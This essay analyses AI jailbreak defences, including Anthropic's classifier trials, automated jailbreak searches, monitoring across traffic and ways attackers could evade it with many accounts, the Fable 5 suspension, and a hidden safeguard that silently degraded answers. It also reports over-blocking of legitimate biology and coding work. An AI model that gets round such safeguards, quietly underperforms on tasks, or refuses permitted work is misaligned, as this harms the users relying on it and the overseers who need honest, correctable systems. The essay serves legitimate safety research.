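Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) describes a more persistent intruder, who targeted Mexican government bodies and whose logs include jailbreak attempts and repeatedly revised prompts. The intruder adapted to responses by hand, as the contestants did in the study by Nasr and colleagues.

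Automation could let less skilled people be just as persistent. Franco's attacking model ran on local graphics cards and found 620 confirmed jailbreaks of Fable 5 with no human expert involved. Criminals show early signs of using similar tools. CyberExperts (2026), summarizing Talos, mentions one who used a program to reword requests in neutral language. People can also pay for someone else's skill. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) found people offering jailbreaks for Claude models, and one who claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's hidden instructions a day after its release, though such sellers have an obvious reason to exaggerate.

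None of this shows that criminals commonly run automated searches against AI safeguards. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026), an account from Google's threat-intelligence team, describes attackers moving from experiments to using models on an industrial scale. But its main examples are of what attackers build with AI, such as a tool for exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, not of how they get past refusals. An automated attacker's skill also still matters. In the contests run by Jain and colleagues, Opus 4.6 won 17% of the time as the attacker and GPT-5.4 won 5%, against the same defenders and with the same number of rounds.

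For now, a defense that fails against experts can still stop many of the people who try to misuse a model, so Nasr and colleagues recommend filters as one layer among several. How long this lasts depends partly on defenders, because criminals will have a reason to pay for better attacks once falsely claiming permission stops working.

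## Safety classifiers from public trials to Claude Fable 5

A false claim of permission can lead a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. It should work less well on a safety classifier, which only judges whether a conversation contains forbidden material. Since 2025, Anthropic has let thousands of people attack its classifiers and has published counts of their hours, queries and successes. Few other records show in such detail how much probing a well-defended chatbot can withstand.

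### What a classifier changes for the attacker

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the first version, which used two classifiers. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it, so that it can cut off a harmful answer partway. Both learn from examples that a language model generates from a written list of principles, the "constitution". In an example from Anthropic's blog post about the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the principles allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. When someone discovers a new kind of attack, the developer can revise the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

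In a single attempt, an attacker now needs a prompt that looks harmless to the first classifier but still gets the model to comply, and an answer that looks harmless to the second classifier but is still useful. If each classifier and the model's own training let through one attempt in ten, and they failed independently, one attempt in a thousand would succeed. Long answers are harder to get through because the output classifier keeps checking. Even if it had only a 10% chance of catching each of 20 harmful passages, the whole answer would get through just 12% of the time. Real classifiers do worse than these calculations suggest, because classifiers trained on the same examples tend to miss the same things.

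An attacker who gets past the classifiers may still get a wrong answer, because the attack itself can make the model less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks of a kind that had beaten the 2025 design. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. The researchers worry about the gap between the two attacks, because it suggests that someone could find a third that reduces accuracy less.

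Developers no longer promise to stop every jailbreak. A classifier learns the line between harmful and harmless from examples. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that this line is always an approximation with gaps that someone can find. In its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said it wanted universal jailbreaks to be "very expensive to produce" and relied on monitoring to catch any that succeeded.

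Making attacks more expensive can be worthwhile even if it only delays attackers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) argues in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that any given capability gets cheaper to build each year, so safeguards on the leading models cannot keep it from criminals forever. But safeguards can delay when it becomes cheap and easy to get, which gives defenders time to prepare.

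### The trials of 2025

Anthropic first tested a prototype of its safety classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a single method that would make the guarded model answer ten forbidden questions, for a prize of up to $15,000. None of them found one, but the prototype wasn't fit to sell because it refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing power.

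Anthropic then built a version that was practical to deploy. In an automated test with 10,000 generated attacks, 86% succeeded against the unguarded model and 4.4% against the guarded one. The classifiers raised the cost of computation by 23.7% and the share of harmless requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals amounts to about 19 in the sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to rule out chance.

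In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a model protected by safety classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used a method that Anthropic considered borderline. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

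Anthropic counts 339 serious participants, those who got past at least one question. They held more than 300,000 chats over about 3,700 hours, or roughly 900 chats and 11 hours each. All 13,960 visitors together held more than 800,000 chats. One universal jailbreak therefore took more than 300,000 chats if only serious participants count as attackers, or more than 800,000 if all visitors do.

### Vulnerabilities per thousand queries

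The January 2026 successor evaluates both sides of a conversation together. The 2025 design evaluated them separately, so it could miss an exchange in which neither side looked harmful alone. Cunningham and colleagues found that a single "exchange classifier" caught more of these attacks but needed 50% more computation than the two earlier classifiers. They offset this increase by checking in two stages. The first stage uses little computation to check everything and passes anything suspicious to a more computationally intensive second stage, so a false alarm in the first stage adds a little computation but doesn't cause a refusal.

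In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the model produces internally as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced those numbers. It sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the second stage. The probe's mistakes also overlapped less with a separate classifier's mistakes than those of two separate classifiers did with each other, so the combination is a little closer to the independent barriers assumed in the arithmetic above.

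To compare designs that had received different amounts of testing, the researchers calculated a rate:

rate = 1,000 × (high-risk vulnerabilities found) / (queries that testers sent)

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. A universal jailbreak does this for all eight. An automated grader scores the detail against a checklist.

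| Design | Queries | Vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Real traffic refused | Added computation (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers attacked the final version for an estimated 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. This is a good result, but it rests on small numbers. If the final version had been no better than the 2025 design, testers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in its 198,000 queries, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. Testers of the rebuilt 2025 design found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries. At that rate, they would find none in 198,000 queries about a third of the time. The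 three newer designs together provide stronger evidence of improvement, since testers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate for the 2025 design.

The rate also depends on whom the researchers counted and how they ran the trial. They left out anyone with 5% or fewer of their queries blocked, because some people had signed up for the free access rather than to attack the system. For the last two designs, they replaced four of the eight questions, let testers practice on the old ones, raised the top prize to $35,000, and paid less for attacks that worked on only some questions. Practice should raise the rate, but smaller partial rewards should lower it, so the net effect is unclear.

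The rate also isn't a chance of success per query, because testers spend most of their queries learning. The one person who broke the final version reported 30 hours of work. An attacker with 1,000 queries therefore doesn't have a fixed 0.5% chance of a breakthrough. A beginner's chance is probably far lower, and an expert who arrives with a half-finished method may need only a few hundred queries.

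Honest users face fewer refusals, but the improvement is smaller than Anthropic's headline figure. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the 2025 design, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The final version also refused slightly more than the two intermediate designs. Its clearest advantage is that it adds only about 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

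### Volunteers, experts and hours

Paid volunteers differ from criminals in ways that make the classifiers look weaker in some respects and stronger in others. The public demo was easier to beat than a real service would be, for two reasons. A grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough to count, while somebody who wanted a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but on a live service it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and patched any weaknesses they found.

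On the other hand, volunteers stop when the prize no longer seems worth the effort. If one person had won the full $35,000 in the last trial, it would have come to about $20 for each hour the group put in. A government or a criminal gang might pay far more. The best evidence of this limit is in a footnote by Cunningham and colleagues: the bounty produced no universal jailbreak against the two-stage design, but experts working outside it found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, government testers had also found a universal jailbreak against an earlier system, which led the company to rework its safeguards instead of just patching the flaw.

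OpenAI runs similar contests but reveals less about them. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty* offered $25,000 for one prompt that would get answers to ten questions on biology and chemistry without triggering moderation. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, from April 2026, offered the same reward for five questions. In July OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. An unclaimed reward would suggest that finding a universal jailbreak would take the invited testers more than $50,000 worth of effort or is beyond them. But participants have to sign a nondisclosure agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether a higher reward means that nobody won the old one.

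UK AISI measures safeguards by how long its own experts take to break them. Its Trends Report compares two leading models released six months apart. Breaking the first model's safeguards against biological misuse took ten minutes, while breaking the second's took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, adds that protection is uneven. One model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but ten minutes for other kinds of harm, and recent models from different companies ranged from 30 minutes to five hours. The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. CNAS reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lasted less than six hours in April 2026.

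Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and the 40-fold gap shows why. The experts broke the first model in ten minutes by applying an attack that was already public, but the seven hours spent on the second included inventing a new one. Still, a model that resists every public attack is much safer from people who can only copy existing attacks. Seven hours of work at $100 an hour would cost $700, so the labor alone doesn't make an attack "very expensive". The main difficulty is finding one of the few people who can do it in seven hours, and keeping an account open while they try.

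### Watching patterns across traffic

UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) reports that an automated search found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's classifiers and for GPT-5's input classifier. The only feedback the search received was whether each query was blocked. It took 660,000 to 800,000 queries, which cost $210 to $330, and used accounts exempt from bans.

The exemption matters more than the price, because an ordinary account that kept triggering the classifier would probably have been closed early on. Each query cost about a twentieth of a cent or less, so neither money nor the small amount of information revealed by each refusal was much of an obstacle. That price also leaves out months of research, and a specialist at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the work even with the institute's help. The institute acknowledges that Anthropic's classifiers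 are meant to stop less skilled people with smaller budgets. The January trial ended at 198,000 queries, less than a third of what the search used, so it does not settle how the newer design would fare.

UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone will solve the problem, because a classifier that checks one conversation at a time can't detect that an attempt is the 400,000th. It recommends that companies also look for suspicious patterns across many conversations. Stateful detection of image attacks uses the same idea, and a search this large produces many attempts to compare.

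A simple count of flags can separate most honest users from a persistent attacker. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless queries, and the operator investigates anyone with five flags in a month. Users who send 1,000 harmless queries a month will average half a flag each, and only about 170 in a million will reach five. An attacker who has half their queries blocked will reach five after about ten.

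The burden falls on honest people whose work resembles an attack. If the classifier flags 5% of a virologist's questions, the virologist will get 50 flags a month and look much like the attacker. An operator who bans automatically at five flags will lose nearly all its virologists, so somebody has to read the conversations or check who the customers are. Both cost money and reduce customers' privacy.

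Monitoring also requires the company to keep records. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customer data, and it concedes that the change has hurt it with customers. Thirty days is long enough to catch even a slow search. An attacker who spread 660,000 queries over 300 days would still have 66,000 of them on record at any time. The attacker could hide better by dividing the queries among many accounts. If the search set off 300,000 flags and each account survived 100 of them, the attacker would need 3,000 accounts, and the cost would depend mainly on the price of a replacement account.

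The other weakness is that monitoring has to detect attackers while they are still searching for a jailbreak, since a finished one needs only one ordinary-looking query per use. If it detects them only afterward, the stored conversations can still help the company find the jailbreak and train the classifier to block it.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, tested this strategy in public. Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had a probe and a classifier to block such work. The cybersecurity classifiers openly passed blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, whereas another of Fable 5's safeguards was at first invisible to users.

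In its *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Anthropic expects the classifiers to hold only "for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 sessions in a test of hacking skill that involved no attempt to evade them, but took 27 turns on average to do so. UK AISI's testers needed a few hours to get answers to single questions about cyberattacks. In about two more days, they sometimes got the model through several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to finish a long task. The institute warned against comparing these times with its other results because it had little time and was adapting its methods to a new kind of test.

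The first public claim of a jailbreak came soon after the release. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a well-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, published screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information available elsewhere. The two sides disagreed partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Pliny had talked the model out of refusing, an old weakness of chatbots, but Anthropic counts only attacks that get serious help past the classifiers.

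Researchers at Amazon reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The report led the US government to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, under export controls that, according to CNAS, it had never before used to restrict an AI model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

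Anthropic thought the order was unjustified. In its statement that day, it called the reported method narrow and said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

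Officials took the report more seriously. CNAS says that they described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner", and that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. CNAS takes no position on how serious the jailbreak was. It blames the lack of an established process for assessing it, and recommends that government agencies reproduce each reported attack, test it on other companies' models and match their response to the risk. Such a process would produce evidence like Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, but Anthropic made that comparison itself and had the most to lose.

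Franco, whose attacks on Fable 5 included automated searches, reached a harsher conclusion in June that even the best models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". This is compatible with Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, because Franco counted individual harmful answers in ten categories, most of them outside the few areas that the strongest classifiers protect.

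The government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, notes that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't cover variations on the technique. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once, though Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

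The patch's new classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic had already given Fable 5 a wider "safety margin" than any earlier model, which means deliberately blocking requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that some users complained of worse performance within days of the model's return.

The safeguards restricted biologists more. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked. An August update cut the number of biology requests rerouted to a less capable model by about 85%, mostly by allowing everyday questions about health and schoolwork. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so professional researchers still could not use the model for much of their work. January's 0.05% refusal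 rate does not indicate how often Fable 5 refuses, because the same technology can refuse few or many requests depending on what the company decides to block.

Anthropic later moved that line for cybersecurity as well. According to its September system card, the next version, Fable 5.1, lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities and permits some inputs that demonstrate them. Much of what the Amazon researchers had to trick Fable 5 into doing in June thus appears to have become permitted within three months. This supports Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was minor, although other models had also improved by then, so the same help gave an attacker less of an advantage.

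### Scoring a jailbreak by its severity

The dispute over Amazon's report might have been shorter if both sides had agreed on how to measure a jailbreak's severity. After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It covers only cybersecurity and runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to get its level.

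| Axis | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on one narrow target | It works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

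If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is level 0. In the full draft, Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before anyone else knew about it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw. Assessors may raise the final level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but they may not lower it.

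The technique in Amazon's report would probably have scored zero too, according to Anthropic's own account of its tests. A company has an obvious interest in a scale that rates the events of its worst month as insignificant, and the score depends on which models count as "existing tools". If the baseline includes every recent model, any single jailbreak will appear to matter less as those models become more capable. Amazon helped draft the scale, which is somewhat reassuring because its researchers made the original report.

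The third axis measures the human effort needed to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack. Needing many retries lowers the score because they normally take many hours of work. If a jailbreak works on 1% of tries and a person needs three minutes to make each try and read the reply, each success takes five hours on average. A jailbreak that works every time is far more dangerous because a criminal can use it a hundred times in the same five hours.

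Many retries need not take much human effort if they are automated. A program could make the same 100 tries unattended for about five cents, at the price per query that UK AISI paid for its more expensive search. Human effort would then be low, so the score should be high by the axis's own definition, yet the guidance still counts many retries as a reason for a low score. Assessors could correct this by raising the final level, but only if they think to do so. The draft would be clearer if it had assessors estimate how many hours of a person's time each success takes.

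Retries might still deserve a lower score because they can expose the attacker. As with attacks on image classifiers, the risk depends on how many failed attempts the safeguards flag, so an assessor would need to know both the number of tries and the number of flags per success.

CNAS proposes four axes of its own: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it survives long tasks, how dangerous the results are, and how many people could obtain or reproduce it. None of them counts retries, but the last would capture automation fairly well, because a program that does the retrying lets people use a jailbreak they could never have managed by hand.

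Tests of Fable 5.1 provide little evidence of how well it resists large automated searches. Two outside firms sent it more than 13,000 requests between them, and neither found a universal jailbreak. One firm got working exploits in four sessions, but only with help from a second, weaker model. In Anthropic's own test, an automated attacker could make up to 400 calls per task. These budgets are sensible for imitating a skilled person, but the outside firms' combined total is about 2% of what UK AISI's shorter search used.

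Anthropic plans to use the score to decide how quickly to respond. It promises to begin countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. It would take longer to fix a jailbreak that scores low because it needs many retries, and in the meantime an attacker could use a program to keep retrying.

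## Claude Fable 5 and the safeguard users could not see

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that gave attackers no refusal to learn from. If a classifier judged that a request concerned building frontier language models, Fable 5 gave a deliberately worse answer without notifying the user. Like the silent risk scores that replaced many CAPTCHAs, the safeguard withheld information from all users, not just attackers. Anthropic withdrew it within two days.

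### One hidden safeguard among several visible ones

Fable 5's other new safeguards were visible to users. On launch day, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 passed certain cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the launch post on these handovers: "Users will be informed whenever this occurs."

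The launch post left out the hidden safeguard, which Anthropic described on page 13 of a 319-page system card. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage. The safeguard applied to requests for help with, for example, the software that prepares and runs a model's main training, or the design of AI chips. Anthropic listed three ways of weakening the answers:

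- changing the prompt before the model reads it;
- adding a "steering vector", a set of numbers that pushes the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction;
- fine-tuning, which here means extra training that adjusts a small part of the model.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened roughly 30% of their answers. The share would be lower if they sent more than that, as AI developers probably do.

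Several news reports described the hidden safeguard incorrectly. The original card lists distillation among the visible safeguards and contrasts the hidden one with them, but WinBuzzer (2026) called the hidden one an anti-distillation safeguard, and OODA Loop's *Anthropic apologizes for invisible Claude Fable guardrails* also connects it with distillation. Someone distilling a model can ask about anything, because the answers are the training data, whereas the hidden safeguard targeted people who wanted engineering help. Fable 5 answered these requests itself, and the card mentioned the measure, but Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that Fable 5 quietly sent them to a lesser model and that the documentation didn't mention it. As late as November 27, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* described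 the measure as if it were still in force.

### Why Anthropic hid it

When Anthropic withdrew the measure, it explained why it had kept the safeguard hidden, in a statement reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The company said that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to get right. It said a hidden one can be narrower, which let it release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

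The argument for hiding the safeguard is that an attacker who is notified of every block can reword a request until the notice disappears. To keep small changes from working, the operator then has to block similar requests too, most of them harmless. thezvi writes that a visible downgrade gives everyone "an oracle". *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) makes the same point with UK AISI's automated search, which beat Anthropic's classifiers using only whether each query was blocked. A slightly worse answer gives such a search much less information than a block notice does.

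Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a visible fallback, and that the hidden safeguard affected 0.03% of traffic. These figures do not show how much of the difference came from hiding the safeguard, because a session can contain many queries and far more people ask about biology than about training infrastructure. Anthropic also gave no false-positive rate for the hidden classifier.

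*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* raises the question of why, if silence is safer, Anthropic didn't use it against cyberattacks, which seem more dangerous. One possible answer is that a hidden failure could do more harm in cybersecurity. A company that asked Fable 5 to check its own software for vulnerabilities and got back an empty list might conclude that the software was secure.

### What honest users lost

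Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus, at $50 per million tokens of output. The blogger mkotlikov, in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, summed up the complaint as "Premium rates for degraded output." Customers could not easily have checked whether their output was degraded. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* had received a visible downgrade while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper, and said the work was so good that only the notice revealed the downgrade.

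Hidden changes also make outside tests less reliable. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports critics' fear that academics could no longer benchmark the model. In the system card, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench, a set of coding tasks, while Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards, scored 84.3%. The card also reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials fell back to Opus 4.8, which probably explains most of the gap. If a safeguard is hidden, an outside tester sees only the lower score and might attribute it to the model itself.

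Users also cannot appeal a decision they never see. When a safeguard is visible, complaints can lead to corrections, as they did with Anthropic's biology safeguard. The day after the release, the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, but by the time Understanding AI published its article, the same question got a normal answer. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that false positives were also the reason for the August cut in biology blocks. Without notices, users could not have identified which requests the hidden safeguard had blocked by mistake, and Anthropic could have widened it without outsiders knowing for sure.

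The worry also spread well beyond the people affected. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reports that almost none of the AI safety researchers its author asked could tell whether their work would trigger the measure, so they hesitated to use Fable 5 at all. They were a small, unrepresentative group of friends, but thezvi doesn't need a precise number to argue that a hidden measure affecting 0.03% of queries does more damage than a visible one affecting 0.3% if the hidden one makes people distrust 3%.

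thezvi partly defends Anthropic by pointing out that every AI company trains its models to suppress some outputs in ways users can't see. Most of those limits concern what a model will discuss, but here the model accepted the task and appeared to perform it at full ability. Lambert, who writes Interconnects, called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him "categorically misaligned".

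### The reversal

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that criticism began within hours of the release and came from both Anthropic's regular critics and AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Late the next day, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

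Anthropic's own apps now openly sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Developers using the programming interface got a refusal by default, with a category explaining why. Attackers as well as honest developers can use that category to learn which safeguard blocked a request. Anthropic also invited users to report mistakes through feedback buttons and an appeal form.

In the revised system card, Anthropic acknowledges that it put robustness and coverage first so that it could launch sooner, and planned to improve precision later. The card does not replace the estimate of 0.03%, so it is unclear how many more requests the visible version blocked. Lambert, who had asked in his original article why Anthropic didn't simply use a visible classifier, welcomed the change but thought it only partly restored the lost trust.

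### Other ways to reveal less

Weakening an answer is one of several ways to obscure a response. The mildest is to make all refusals look alike, so that an attacker can't tell which safeguard triggered the refusal or how close the query came to passing. The attacker can still see whether a query passed, which is the only feedback UK AISI's search needed.

An operator can also delay its responses. If each response took ten seconds and the attacker sent one query at a time, the shorter of UK AISI's searches, at 660,000 queries, would take 76 days. Sending 100 at a time would reduce that to about 18 hours. Honest users would also wait ten seconds for every answer, so delay works best when the operator applies it only to accounts that already look suspicious.

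Random refusals do little to hinder attackers, and they inconvenience honest users. An operator can't let harmful requests through at random, so it can only add noise by refusing some acceptable ones. Suppose it refuses 10% of acceptable requests at random. An attacker who repeats each refused query once will mistake an acceptable query for a blocked one only 1% of the time, and will send at most twice as many queries. The operator could make repetition useless by giving the same request the same random verdict every time, but then an honest user who tried again would be refused again.

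Recent research mostly uses randomness to disrupt the attack itself. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) adds noise to the prompt or to the model's internal calculations. Jailbreaks are fragile, so a little noise can make the model refuse again, but some settings turn the answer into gibberish. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) disrupts a prompt and then repairs it to keep the model more useful, and also analyzes such defenses theoretically. Both papers report that their methods withstand adaptive attacks. Independent tests would be more convincing, since most of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well in their developers' own tests.

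Decoy answers go furthest, because they give the attacker false information. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) notes that attackers use ordinary refusals to improve their prompts. In its defense, when the model refuses a request, a second system writes a harmless reply that looks like a successful jailbreak, often in a code such as Morse, so that the attacker's software stops searching. *HoneyTrap* (2026) instead keeps the attacker busy, using a component instructed to give vague, overlong replies that make success seem close.

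Decoys could greatly increase the time a person must spend on an automated attack. Suppose 1% of tries succeed and a program picks out the successes for a person to read. Without decoys, the person reads one reply per success. If every refusal becomes a decoy that fools the program, the person has to read 100 replies on average to find one success. At three minutes per reply, that takes five hours instead of three minutes.

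Decoys lose this advantage if the attacker's program learns to recognize them. They are also the worst form of obfuscation for honest users. If the model mistakes a nurse's question for a harmful request, the nurse might receive a convincing but useless reply and act on it. Safety testers who count jailbreaks automatically would count decoys as successes, and might report that a secure model was unsafe.

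The published defense most similar to Fable 5's hidden measure may be JBShield, which steers a model toward safe behavior instead of giving a fixed refusal. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) found that steering made an attack designed to defeat JBShield succeed less often, but did not stop it.

Many of the image-classifier defenses that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner bypassed in 2018 hid the signal that the standard attack followed, but the classifiers still made the same mistakes. Fable 5's hidden safeguard was similarly limited. It left the model's full ability in place, so anyone whose request the safeguard's classifier missed still got full help.

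### How long it could have stayed hidden

Two commenters on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* disagreed about how well the measure would have worked. One thought Chinese developers would recognize weakened answers within a few hours. The other doubted this, because a rival who had never seen the model's best work on AI research would have nothing to compare the weakened answers with.

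A rival could still compare Fable 5's results on different kinds of task. Suppose it completes a share p of ordinary coding tasks and a smaller share q of equally hard tasks that trigger the safeguard. To have a 90% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the rival needs about this many tasks of each kind:

n = 8.6 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The table assumes that Fable 5 completes 80% of ordinary tasks and that each task uses $1 worth of output, or 20,000 tokens.

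| Success on weakened tasks | Tasks of each kind | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 40 | $80 |
| 70% | about 320 | $640 |
| 78% | about 7,100 | $14,200 |

The middle row is close to the difference between Fable 5 (80%) and Opus 4.8 (69.2%) on SWE-bench Pro, another set of coding tasks. The main difficulty is making sure that both kinds of task are equally hard. A rival could check this by giving the same tasks to another company's model. That comparison would add more uncertainty and might double the number of tasks, but the cost would still be trivial for an AI developer.

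The table also shows a conflict within the strategy, since a larger drop in quality would hinder a rival more but be easier to detect. A drop of two percentage points, for example, would be hard to detect but would hardly hinder anyone. Anthropic's system card reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which could have alerted an attentive user.

But Anthropic had already disclosed the safeguard, so a rival would gain little by proving it existed. Withholding the notice does much more to hinder a rival looking for a way around the safeguard, who needs to know whether a particular request triggered it. With a visible notice, the rival could find out with one query. Without one, the rival would have to run the same request repeatedly and test the answers. Even if the rival knew the normal success rate was 80%, it would take about 155 runs to detect a drop to 70%, or 19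 to detect a drop to 50%. At $1 a run, a search as long as UK AISI's shorter one would cost between $12 million and $102 million, instead of a few hundred dollars.

Anthropic was right that hiding the safeguard makes automated probing much harder, at least on these assumptions. It is less clear that the secrecy would have protected much. A rival who wants faster training software can run the code Fable 5 writes and keep the parts that work, even without knowing which answers were weakened. The safeguard would then slow the rival only by reducing the share of useful answers.

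Secrecy might have hidden the safeguard better from independent auditors than from rivals. An auditor who sampled typical traffic would need about 10,000 queries for a 95% chance of getting at least one weakened answer, and could not tell which answer was weakened. A rival asking only about AI training would trigger the safeguard constantly.

Existing audit methods would not have filled the gap. They are designed to catch companies that advertise one model and secretly provide another. *API-TAIL* (2026) detects a substitution that affects 10% of answers with a few hundred requests, for a few cents in fees, and its false alarms on 26 honest services stayed within the limit it set. But this kind of test compares a service with a trusted copy of the advertised model, and outsiders had no such copy of Fable 5. A substitution in 0.03% of answers would also be far harder to find. *Which Model Is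 Actually Serving You?* (2026) explains that when only a small share of queries carries evidence, the auditor has to collect more queries rather than longer responses. If the number of requests grew only in proportion to the rarity of substitutions, *API-TAIL* would need around 100,000 instead of 300.

A company that wanted to deceive auditors could make substituted answers even harder to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that the company could recognize specially constructed test queries and answer them with the genuine model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) adds that the company could mix genuine and substituted answers at random. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did either, but an outsider could not have ruled it out from Fable 5's answers alone.

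### Announcing a safeguard without revealing when it acts

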